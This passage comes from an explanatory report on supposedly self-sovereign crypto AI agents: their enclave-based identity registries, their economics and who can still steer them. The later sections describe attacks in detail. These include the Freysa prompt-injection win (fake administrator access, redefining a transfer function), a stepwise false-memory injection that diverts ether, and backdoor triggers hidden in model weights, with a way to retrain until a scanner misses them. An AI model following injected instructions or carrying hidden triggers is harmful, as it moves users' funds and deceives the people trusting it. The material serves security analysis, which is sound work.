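Token 900 still belongs to the developer. The developer can't sign with *A*, but can edit the registration file, sell the token, or replace *A* with the address of a key on a laptop.

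If the developer sells the token, the registry clears the agent's wallet, and the buyer has to prove control of a wallet before listing it. The old ratings stay with the token. Singh warns that an old identity with a clean record can be sold, so a reader should check for changes of ownership before trusting its history. A developer who keeps the token and only changes the wallet doesn't trigger the automatic clearing. Number 900 keeps its score of 100, although the agent's listed wallet is now on the laptop. An artist who compares the addresses will notice the change.

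In the first draft of ERC-8004, only the agent's own address could change its entry. An agent with its key in an enclave would have controlled its entry from the start. The later version made identities transferable tokens, so that existing wallets and marketplaces could handle them. Developers can restore much of the original arrangement by transferring the token to *A*. The agent's code then controls the entry, much as with the self-owning accounts of ERC-8181, but nobody can correct the entry if the enclave loses the key.

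The owner's address can also make control look more concentrated than it is, because an owner need not run the agent. According to Xiong and colleagues, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. A contract belonging to another project, Olas, held 605 tokens for separate services. Anyone who assumed that the owner was in control would have attributed all these agents to two parties.

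Somebody also controls the registry itself. Chain.Love describes the identity contract as upgradeable, and its own copy of the registries on the Filecoin network has a named owner address. Whoever can upgrade the contract might be able to change its entries, although the earlier ones would remain in the blockchain's log.

### When a validation goes out of date

Suppose the validator gives the agent its score of 100 on 1 March. On 10 March the signers who approve its code install a version that takes orders from a website. The key-management service gives the new version the old keys, including the key of *A*. On 15 March the artist finds the same score and wallet, and the agent signs the random number correctly. Every check in step 7 succeeds, but a person now decides who gets the grants.

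The validation was correct when the validator made it, but ERC-8004 doesn't require a new one after an update. It records the time of the validator's last answer but sets no expiry date. Marlin, which offers its enclaves for such validations, writes that the agent's logic runs exactly as deployed. That is true of each deployment separately, so evidence about an earlier deployment doesn't show what is running now. Ratings have the same problem because, as Singh notes, last month's feedback describes the agent as it was then.

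A validator can answer the same request more than once, so it could recheck the agent daily, and the artist's software could ignore answers more than a day old. An update might still go unnoticed for up to a day. For a large payment, the artist would do better to ask the agent for a new quote that contains the random number. The artist must then run the full check on that quote, and the registry serves mainly as a directory.

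In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer using the name maceip proposed tying each validation to particular code. The validator would hash together the agent's number, the code's measurement, the person or organisation that authorised the action, the limits of that permission and a few other values. Nobody could then pass off a validation of the March code as one of the April code. The artist would still need recent evidence of which code is running.

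### Who chooses the validator

Under ERC-8004, the agent's owner, or someone the owner has authorised, chooses the validator. Only that validator can respond, but it can be anyone, so a developer could name a second wallet of their own and use it to give the agent the top score of 100. The standard also leaves payment and penalties to each validation service. Even an honest validator might carelessly verify the chip's signature without reading the code.

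The same score can also mean different things. A contributor to the forum thread runs a validator that judges whether a proposed action is wise. In the contributor's example, a score of 78 means 78% confidence in a verdict of "caution". Someone who assumes that 100 means "passed" would mistake this warning for a fairly good mark. The contributor suggests standard tags to distinguish such judgments from attestations and repeated calculations.

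Developers have proposed several ways to make validators more reliable. One extension would let a group of validators give a joint answer, which could require a majority, a unanimous vote, or only one approval. The last rule would make the group only as reliable as its most careless member. In the code *erc 8004*, from the blockchain project Oasis, the validator runs in an enclave and derives its key for submitting answers inside that enclave, which should stop the people running it from submitting answers by hand.

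Another design, described in the *ERC-8004* thread, requires a deposit. Anyone can dispute an answer within a set time, and the loser forfeits the deposit. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until only one step of the calculation remains, which takes 11 rounds for a calculation of four billion steps. This can show whether a program produced the right result, but not whether a developer secretly kept a copy of a key, because there is no calculation to repeat in that case.

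A verifying contract is the strongest option for checking the quote because it applies the same published rules to everyone. But it can only compare *M* with a number that somebody has supplied, so someone still has to read the code behind that number.

The specification acknowledges that it can link a registration file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. Likewise, a recorded hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the entry was made, but not that its contents were ever true. One critic in the *ERC-8004* thread called the standard "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints", meaning the addresses where agents can be reached. This fairly describes the official contracts on the main networks, as long as they lack the validation registry.

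### 0G's Agentic ID

The blockchain company 0G ties an agent's identity more closely to its enclave. Its Agentic ID, which runs on a test network, represents each agent by a token under ERC-7857, a standard for tokens linked to an agent's encrypted data. According to 0G, the agent's "seal key" stays inside the enclave, where the owner can't see it. People deploy agents through a service called the attestor, which 0G says doesn't keep the key. The agent's settings and memory are stored encrypted, and only the running enclave can decrypt them.

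The agent signs every response. The recipient checks that the signature matches the seal recorded on the blockchain, that the response matches the signed hash, and that the hashes of any data the agent declares are on the blockchain. As with the signed posts that Nous Research suggested, anything the owner wrote on a laptop would fail the signature check.

The company advertises "Sovereign agents, provably yours". "Yours" refers to the owner, who launches the agent from a personal wallet, supplies its configuration and funds the machine. The owner can also supply the key to an account with a model provider. A valid signature therefore doesn't rule out that the owner influenced a response through the agent's instructions or the model account.

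0G says the attestor doesn't "keep" the key, but that doesn't rule out the attestor handling it briefly when the agent is created. A checker would have to read the code to find out. According to 0G Labs (2026), the company's main network has only ERC-8004's ordinary identity and reputation registries, which were added to the standard's official address list on 11 June 2026.

### An identity built into the network

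An enclave-held key doesn't identify one particular program, since an updated version can inherit it. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, criticises ERC-8004 as a "wrapper", because the registered file describes the agent from outside the computation. Suzuki's alternative, called cryptographic individuality, calculates the agent's neural network from its private key:

*W* = HKDF(*sk*, *tag*)

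Here *sk* is the private key, *tag* is a fixed label, and HKDF is a function that turns a secret into as many random-looking numbers as needed. Those numbers, *W*, become the network's weights.

When the agent starts, it publishes a hash of its network's weights, *W*, on the Solana blockchain, with a zero-knowledge proof that the weights came from its key, *sk*. Each time the agent advances, it signs the new state and submits another proof that it used the same weights. Solana's computers reject the step if the proof fails. This replaces trust in an enclave's hardware with trust in cryptography and the software that implements it, at least for the connection between the key and the network.

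Suzuki ran such an agent for 2.36 days on a Solana test network. The host had to resume it twice, but the network rejected none of its steps. In a separate test, the network rejected substituted weights. Agents with different keys behaved differently, while a copy with the same key behaved identically.

That last result means anyone who has *sk* can run the same agent. Suzuki's proofs don't show who has the key, and Suzuki acknowledges that an operator can still halt or seize the agent. An enclave could keep *sk* secret, but people might still influence the agent through what it perceives. In an extended version, a designated service signs the data the agent receives about its environment. Whoever controls that service could steer the agent without changing any weights.

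The method would be hard to apply to the agents in ERC-8004's registry that use language models. Suzuki's network has 416 weights, which never change. A language model has billions and gets its abilities from training, so nobody could produce a useful one by generating its weights from a random key. Developers can instead record a hash of the trained weights, but every agent that uses the same model will have the same hash.

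## Can an agent pay for its own hosting?

An operator who pays for an agent's machine and language model can end the agent by cancelling a bank card, even after locking themselves out of its accounts and giving up the right to change its code. Hu and colleagues write that owners of ordinary agents can terminate them at any moment because they pay the running costs. An enclave doesn't change this, so an operator who pays the bills can't truthfully claim to be unable to stop the agent.

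For a short experiment, an operator could simply pay a host for a year in advance and give up the right to a refund. tee_hee_he's makers had to cover only a week. Followers could also take over the bills, since anyone can send cryptocurrency to an agent's address. An agent that has to last longer needs an income or large savings.

### The break-even condition

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an agent counts as self-funding if its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs:

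E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue, and E[R] is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. The table describes each cost term and gives an estimate for a small enclave-hosted agent over 30 days.

| Term | What it covers | With a cheap model | With an expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Running the language model | $1.10 | $146.88 |
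| C_tool | Outside services, here X's charge for each post | $21.60 | $21.60 |
| C_cloud | Renting the enclave machine and storage | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| C_tx | Fees for cryptocurrency transactions | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| C_retry | Model calls and posts that fail and have to be repeated | $2.27 | $16.85 |
| Total | | $75.97 | $236.33 |

This agent posts every half hour, as tee_hee_he did. For each post, the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 100, for a total of 7.3 million tokens in 30 days. At September 2026 prices, the cheap model, gpt-oss-120b, costs $0.15 per million output tokens, and the expensive one, Claude Opus 5.5, costs $20. Input tokens usually cost less, so the first row is, if anything, too high. The rent, transaction fees and 10% failure rate are assumptions.

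A small agent can therefore be cheap to run, and the choice of model affects the bill more than anything else in the table. An agent that runs continuously costs more. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an operating cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5, or about $720 over 30 days.

An agent can satisfy the condition and still run out of money, because the condition concerns averages. Suppose the cheap agent has $200 and each month has a one in twelve chance of receiving $1,200. Its expected revenue is $100 a month, above its costs of $76. But the chance that it receives nothing in the first two months is (11/12)², or 84%, and it would then have $48 left, too little to pay for the third. So an agent with irregular income needs either large reserves or a sponsor who helps in bad months, and the sponsor could refuse.

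### Truth Terminal's gift and its token

The best-known payment to an agent was a gift of $50,000 in bitcoin, which Marc Andreessen gave to Truth Terminal in 2024. If the money had kept its value, it would have paid the cheap agent's bills for about 55 years and the expensive one's for almost 18. At 4% annual interest, about $23,000 would cover the cheap agent's costs indefinitely if prices didn't rise. An agent that only posts can therefore pay for its hosting with one large gift instead of business income.

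Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal secured this money independently. However, its maker, Andy Ayrey, approved its posts at the time and controlled its wallet, so the gift did not make the bot any more independent of him.

Hu and colleagues write that fans launched the GOAT token, but *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that Truth Terminal issued it. The first version fits better with the other accounts, in which the bot endorsed an existing token. Both papers put the token's peak valuation at $1 billion in December 2024. Most of the tokens belonged to other people, so that sum was not the bot's income.

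Even an agent that owns part of its token can't sell at the quoted price. Suppose an agent has 5% of its tokens when they are worth $500,000 in total, so that its share is worth $25,000 on paper. People trade the token through a pool, a smart contract that contains 10% of the tokens and $50,000. Pools of the commonest kind set prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. When the agent sells its 5%, the pool's share of the tokens rises from 10% to 15%, and its dollars must fall to:

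$50,000 × 10 / 15 = $33,333

The agent receives the difference, $16,667, before fees. The sale also cuts the token's valuation from $500,000 to about $222,000, which is likely to alarm the other holders.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala built an experiment, Spore.fun, in which agents had to fund themselves with such tokens. It launched on 25 December 2024, and its makers called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong studied it for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the first agent, analysed the agents' transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the developers.

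An agent's life was supposed to go like this:

1. The new agent launches its own memecoin through Pump.fun, a token service on Solana. It generates its X credentials inside an enclave.
2. It posts on X to attract buyers. Money from the token goes into its treasury, which pays the rent for its enclave on Phala's network.
3. If the token's fully diluted valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. Its code creates a wallet and a token for each child and copies the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often the child posts.
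4. If the token misses that target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and any remaining money goes to a common treasury.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that a parent could have two children at the threshold, and that holders of the parent's token voted on the children's characteristics and purpose. These votes are hard to reconcile with the project's rule that only AI may create AI.

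The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, only the first of these 14 agents was still alive. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet contained $114,072.

Much of the trouble came from snipers, the traders and bots that watched the parents' public wallets. When a parent launched a child's token, snipers bought the first tokens in the same block of transactions, before ordinary buyers could. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out Generation 1. Since the first agent survived, they probably mean the earliest attempts to launch children.

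In response, the developers rewrote the launch code. Their first version spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that this amounted to a scam announced in advance. A later version launched candidates one at a time, dropped any with suspicious purchases and published a token's address only once the buying looked natural.

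Other people interfered with the agents through X. The agents stored every reply they received and drew on these replies for later posts, so trolls repeated an insult until an agent used it too. Adam and Eve had the same code but responded differently when a developer proposed letting people contribute to their children's design. Adam posted that it wanted no such features, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to their stored experiences and to chance, not to intention. Tong then wrote separate rules for the two families. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept human proposals and reserve fixed shares of their money for trading, running costs and a payment to the parent.

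The Spore.fun agents relied heavily on people, although they were meant to fend for themselves. Developers wrote their defences and turned two posts into policy, and traders supplied the money. The developers also kept a kill switch that could end any agent, however well the enclaves guarded its keys.

The first agent's $114,072 suggests that a popular token can pay for years of computing. But Hu and Rong don't report what its computing cost or how much of the balance it could have sold without lowering the price. The rules also tested popularity more than self-support, because an agent that could easily pay for its hosting still had to shut down if its token stayed below $500,000. Hu and Rong found that waves of public excitement mattered more than anything in the agents' original design. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls this class of agents fragile because most of them have only one source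 of money, usually a memecoin.

### Agents that looked for customers

The six agents of *OpenLife* tried to earn money by working. They started in spring 2026 with a fixed balance of $600, and the researchers intended to let them run until it was gone. None earned enough to keep running, so the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May. An agent named sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger on its 85th day for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

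*OpenLife* gives two reasons for the shortfall. The agents were good at assigned tasks but much worse at finding work that would keep them running. They also have few ways to earn money online, since websites ask for phone numbers and proof that a visitor is human. The researchers therefore created the agents' accounts and repaired their faults.

Agents on iLands, a commercial platform, have looked for customers by email. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen such messages in six weeks. One agent, Yun, wrote that its service had received no orders in 26 days. Many of the agents offered to write articles for pay, though the editors could have generated these with ChatGPT for free. Others offered services such as fact-checking.

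Another iLands agent, Sarah Kelly, did find a buyer. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes paying it $5 for an article and $3 for an extension. According to the agent's article, it pays for its activity in credits worth about a tenth of a cent each. A short reply costs about ten credits, and a whole day costs from a few hundred to a few thousand, so the $8 would last between a few days and a few weeks. The agent had first relied on gifts, then on jobs within the platform. Bronsdon can vouch for the $8, but the other figures come from the agent's own text. He bought the article because he was curious about agents that support themselves, and that curiosity will probably fade as more of them write to strangers.

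Better equipment hasn't guaranteed income either. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent named Saul received a working iPhone app, a computer, unlimited use of its model, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The app gained five users and no revenue, and Saul's balance fell to $250.50. The company puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes costs beyond the $99.50 drop in the balance. Saul's model also read 320.7 million tokens, which would cost $160 even at $0.50 per million.

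Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an AI operator that sells a $39 guide to running a business the way it does. It had made no sales by its second day, which proves little. But it had also found another AI that sold similar products and whose website still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* cites one more encouraging case, a LinkedIn post in which an agent's builder reported that it earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. If that income continued, it would easily cover either budget in the table above. But the figure is the builder's own report, and the money came from a platform that could stop paying.

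None of these agents is known to have run in an enclave. Running in one wouldn't have changed their sales much, since their problem was finding paying customers.

### Automaton

The most ambitious recent attempt is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software for agents that must pay their own running costs. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it in February 2026. When an automaton first starts, it generates an Ethereum wallet. It then uses stablecoins to buy computing and model use from a linked service, Conway Cloud, which doesn't require a human account. The software checks the balance regularly. When money runs short, it switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often, which is sensible because the model can account for much of the bill. The agent stops when the balance reaches zero.

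The project's description states that "the only path to survival is honest work that others voluntarily pay for," but the same page lists a command that lets the creator send an agent more money. Wen also paid for the infrastructure. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an interview summary, reports that he loaded $1,000 of server credits at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached his credit card limits. He said thousands of automatons were running but was vague about which of them made money, saying that successful traders don't reveal their methods. Christopher's *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) states that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale.

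*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a self-account by the automaton Tiphis, reports more than 230 hours of operation, a remaining balance of about $7.61 and 371 child agents, all dead. The article lists "revenue models that actually work", such as technical writing and paid tools, but gives no income figures for any of them, and it ends with a request for tips.

Automaton's claim to need no human operator is also weak because the person who starts it can presumably copy its wallet's private key. Under the published instructions, that person runs the software on their own computer, where it creates the wallet, and the project's description doesn't mention enclaves. With the key, they could take all of an automaton's money even if it paid every bill.

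Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the project two days after its announcement. In a post quoted by ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to increasing the "feedback distance between humans and AIs" and wrote that such agents produced slop instead of solving people's problems. According to CryptoRank, he also objected that a project presented as decentralised depended on large technology companies. Conway Research's list of models supports this second objection, as it includes closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Christopher thought the direction deserved Buterin's scepticism but wanted more such experiments in controlled settings. He also cited a reply from software developer Nader Dabit, who argued that cryptocurrency had always advanced through strange experiments.

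### What freelance work would pay

There is stronger evidence that agents can do paid work than that they get paid for it. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as a success if human judges find the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a success rate of 2.5%, which was the best result in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

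The Decoder gives 16.1% for the same model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The 16.1% figure matches 35 successes out of 218, and the lower figure matches 38 out of 240, so the center may have finished the remaining projects later.

These results allow a rough test of the break-even condition. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. If clients paid in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent's expected revenue per project would be its success rate multiplied by $600. 新智元 also reports the most each agent could spend on a project.

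| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

An agent that always spent up to its limit would lose money with Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 and roughly break even with Opus 4.8. The real outcome could be better if agents spent less than their limit, or worse if the projects they completed were the cheaper ones. Each agent could also use an Nvidia A100 graphics processor for up to 24 hours, which a self-supporting agent would have to rent.

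An agent would do much better financially if it could tell in advance which projects it could finish, because it would earn $600 while spending at most $150. But models judge such work badly. When the center tried using AI judges instead of people, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times.

Stronger models have appeared since July, so the current rate is probably higher. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the research group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and project planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met the group's standards for human work to an average of 65%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. A self-supporting agent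 also has to find clients, agree on terms and collect payment, which these tests leave out.

Those clients can use the same models. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Upwork said that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the first quarter, but their average value fell 13%. If a customer can get a model to do a job for a dollar, an agent that uses that model can't charge much more. An enclave-hosted agent might do better by selling something that depends on the enclave, such as work on confidential files that its operator can't read.

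Trading requires capital but no customers. The cheap agent's costs of about $912 a year are 9% of a $10,000 fund, and the expensive agent's are 28%. Each would have to earn that much after trading fees every year to keep its fund from shrinking. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions several studies of trading agents, but no enclave-hosted agent seems to have published accounts showing that it covers its costs from trading profits.

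### What money can't buy

Having a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't make an agent independent. A wallet lets software pay without a person's approval, but ordinary banking can do that too, as Saul's checking account and virtual Visa card show. Allen and colleagues think cryptocurrency payments are promising for agents, partly because of their low fees, but they want supporters to measure the advantages over ordinary payment systems, not just show that such payments are possible.

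A wallet makes an agent more independent if its key exists only in an enclave, because the operator then can't take the money back, though the agent's code may still give it away. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes one arrangement in which an agent's copies share a wallet with their developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. In another, each agent has a private wallet and passes on part of its surplus above a set limit. The developer can't empty this wallet, but a low limit leaves the agent with little to cover a month of low earnings. The paper predicts that developers will prefer these arrangements at first because they bring in money.

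An agent with money also needs suppliers who will accept its payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that a self-funding agent still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity, and that anyone who shuts down the machine disables the agent, however much money it has. X sells API credits only to buyers with a verified phone number, so an agent with enough money may still need a person's help before it can pay for a post. OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency, which removes one such obstacle as long as that policy lasts.

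To find out whether an operator can shut down an agent by interfering with its payments, a checker needs to know more than the wallet's balance. The published code should show whether the agent pays its suppliers directly and whether anyone else can withdraw its money. The checker also needs to find out whose name is on the hosting account and whether another host would accept the agent's money if the first closed the account.

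## If the operator is shut out, who else can steer the agent?

People can influence an agent without having any credentials. Even if its makers have no passwords to its accounts, can't change its code, don't own its machine and don't pay its bills, they still wrote its instructions and can reply to its posts like anybody else. A company trained its model, strangers write to it every day, and people who own a token connected with it gain or lose money depending on what it posts.

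A formula from Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study of cryptocurrency agents, helps to locate each of them. At every step the agent has a context:

c = (p, d, k, h)

Here *p* is what users have just written to it, *d* is outside data such as web pages and prices, *k* is fixed knowledge supplied in advance, and *h* is the stored history of earlier exchanges. The model, *M*, turns the context into a probability for each action *a* that the agent might take:

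P(a | c) = M(c)

If *k* includes the standing instructions, whoever writes those instructions decides *k*, and the model's maker decides *M*. The public writes *p* and much of *d*, and the agent may store both in *h*. Token holders move prices, which can also enter through *d*. An enclave stops the host from altering these values inside the machine, but they all originally came from people outside it.

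### The authors

Nous Research and Teleport wanted to prove that no human controls an agent in any way "besides setting up the system and its security checkpoints in the first place". That is a large exception, because setting up the system includes deciding what the agent is for.

The influence of the agent's authors doesn't fade much with time either. Hu and colleagues point out that current agents run on fixed, already trained models. Criticism from users goes into the agent's memory but doesn't change the model or the prompt that describes the agent's character.

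Authors can also settle many decisions in advance by setting general rules. Sxysama, the enclave agent with two personalities, invited people to tweet their projects at it and gave out tokens on a test network. According to *TEE.CEO*, only projects that scored more than 30 points received a response. Whoever chose that threshold and the scoring rules influenced every result.

The imaginary agent that gives one of five artists $50 a day could be even more one-sided. If its prompt says to prefer ceramics and only one of the five is a potter, its makers have practically chosen the winner before launch. They could truthfully say they haven't interfered since then, but anyone who read the prompt would see that this is weak evidence of the agent's independence.

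### The model's maker

Patlan and colleagues found that training can make a model much harder for an attacker to steer. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, further on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted false memories and 3,000 harmless requests, then tried 121 attacks on both the original and the retrained model. The original did what the attacker wanted 85.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 1.7% of the time.

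The retraining made this model safer, but retraining can also make a model less safe. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of further training removed an open-weight model's safety guardrails entirely.

A company that trains a general model rarely has any one agent in mind, and it can't change a copy already in the agent's enclave. If the company also runs the model for the agent, it can alter individual answers too. An operator who trains the model can choose the training material with that agent in mind. Andy Ayrey, for example, trained Truth Terminal's model on conversations he chose. Locking him out of the X account would have stopped him from selecting posts, but his choice of training material would still have affected every post.

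### The Freysa contest

In November 2024 a game called Freysa tested whether strangers could move an agent's money just by writing to it. The developers gave a bot control of a prize pool and told it never to send the money to anyone. Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the prompt and source code.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that players paid for each message, starting at $10, and that the price rose by 0.78% with each further message, up to $4,500. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of the fees went to the prize pool and 30% to the developers. Anyone who persuaded the bot to transfer money would win the whole pool.

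In total, 195 players sent 482 messages. One player posed as a security auditor, and another appealed to trust between humans and machines. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, took $47,316.05 with a message that cost about $450. According to The Decoder, the winner pretended to have administrator access, kept the bot from adding warnings, and told it that its transfer function was for accepting incoming money. When the winner then offered a $100 donation, the bot called the function to accept it and paid the winner instead.

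The developers did well too. If fees supplied the whole pool, their share was about $20,000.

*Freysa*, by onchainlu, describes a design with an enclave for the keys and a committee that must approve updates. It isn't clear whether the first game already used them, but neither would have protected the prize, because the winner didn't steal a key or change any code. The winner tricked the model into sending the entire pool, which the code allowed and only the prompt prohibited. The grant-giving agent's limit is in its code, so the same trick would win at most $50 a day.

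One of the 482 attempts on Freysa succeeded, and rising fees made those attempts expensive. The same success rate would give less protection to an agent that reads ordinary replies on X, where there is no such barrier and one person could try hundreds of messages in a few days.

### False memories

Patlan and colleagues attacked agents built with ElizaOS, a toolkit from Eliza Labs that keeps private keys where the model can't read them. They connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a reply asking it to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and then with real money.

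This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as information. Patlan and colleagues stopped this one by putting outside text between markers and telling the model to treat everything there as data. They then got around the defence through the agent's memory:

1. An attacker writes to the agent on Discord, a chat service. The message contains an invented record of earlier exchanges, in which transfers go to the attacker's address, and ends with a harmless question about flowers.
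2. The agent answers only the question, but stores the whole message.
3. Later, a different user asks the agent on X to send ether to somebody.
4. The agent looks up its history, which X and Discord share, and finds the invented record.
5. It sends the ether to the attacker.

The user in step 3 did nothing wrong and had no reason to suspect a message on another platform. The researchers built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks to measure this danger. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the strongest models they tested, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model.

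The benchmark inserted the false memories directly, so that figure applies only once one is in place and doesn't measure how often a stranger could plant one. The newest model in the study dates from early 2025. Stronger models resisted both attacks better than weaker ones, so today's models may resist them better still.

An enclave would block one other attack in the study, in which the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database, as long as the database was inside the enclave. But the enclave would still store the Discord message like any other, and a genuine post from X may still contain a lie. Allen and colleagues conclude that enclaves can keep a corrupt host away from an agent's memory but are poorly suited to judging whether new content is malicious.

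Something similar happened to one of the Spore.fun agents. A developer told Hu and colleagues that people spammed the agent's feed with "Betty's token" until it "believed it owned that token". The spamming took persistence but no technical skill.

### A phrase agreed beforehand

An agent's makers can still reach it as members of the public, and they could have set it up in advance to respond to their signals. Suppose the makers of the grant-giving agent arrange for its model to favour any portfolio that contains the words "heron at low tide". After launch they tell one artist to put the phrase on her website, and she wins the next grant. A week later they tell her to remove the phrase, and they give it to another artist.

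The makers never log in, the enclave's measurement stays the same, and every attestation quote is valid. Their claim of exclusive control is true because they have no credentials, but they still choose the winner every day, so their claim of non-interference is false.

The agent's makers could put the rule in its prompt, but publishing the code would expose the rule unless the prompt is in an encrypted setting that outsiders can't read. A bare instruction to reward a strange phrase would alarm any reader, so the makers might instead write that the agent should value "a feeling for tidal landscapes", which looks like a matter of taste.

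They could also hide the rule in the model's weights. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) defines such a backdoor as a rule that produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and leaves behaviour on other input unchanged. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example in Gaperon-8B, whose developers trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Someone testing the model with ordinary English would probably never discover the trigger.

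A trigger can be a fixed phrase or a set of short pieces scattered through a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* deals with backdoors that depend on who is speaking. *SilentCall* (2026), which examines backdoors in open-weight agents, points out that cleaning the agent's input can't remove a trigger that nobody knows.

Comparing hashes doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the published model, because the hashes still match. Signed answers would only prove that this model wrote them.

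### Looking for the trigger

Allen and colleagues write that even someone with the weights has no generally effective way to detect backdoors. Tools that work in some cases have appeared recently.

The best-documented tool for finding hidden triggers may be a scanner from Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the scanner tries to make a model repeat memorised training examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that vary.

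Those results are less reassuring if the makers are dishonest, because they can run the same scanner before they publish and retrain the model if the scanner flags it. If each attempt has the same 5 in 41 chance of escaping detection, they would need about eight attempts on average.

Other methods find only phrases related to a trigger, not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a certain marker about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that list would have good reason to distrust the model, but might not be suspicious of a list of phrases about birds and tides.

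Detectors can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. In controlled tests they separated normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known detector. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still lists triggers that change, or that depend on general features of the text, as difficult cases. The title of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) suggests that triggers can be found in fine-tuned models like Truth Terminal's, but the paper also cites recent research on undetectable backdoors.

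For now, makers who want followers to believe them should not train the model themselves. They can choose an open-weight model that an unrelated company released before the project began, use it unmodified and publish its hash. The model might still contain a backdoor, but to use it, the makers would have needed the company's help to plant it or someone to tell them the trigger.

Makers still have a milder advantage, because they can try thousands of messages on a private copy of the agent and learn which kinds sway it. If they publish everything needed to run a copy, their followers can do the same.

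### Token holders

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked with these agents and studied ten recorded talks. They describe a loop in which an agent's posts attract buyers for its token, the money attracts attention, and the agents "optimize" their stories to attract more of both.

A token's price can influence an agent with a fixed model only if the agent's code responds to it. Spore.fun's code shut down agents whose tokens did badly for too long. Token holders could therefore get an agent shut down by selling their tokens, separately from any formal votes they had.

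A single large holder, whose sale could sharply cut the token's price, can use such a rule to pressure the agent. The holder could threaten to sell unless the agent writes friendlier posts, and the agent might comply if its model receives the threat and has been told to keep its token alive.

Developers can also let the model see the token's price beside its recent posts. The model would then tend to write more of whatever came before a rise, so holders could reward flattery by buying. Developers who own many tokens could do the same, and an attestation quote would not reveal it.

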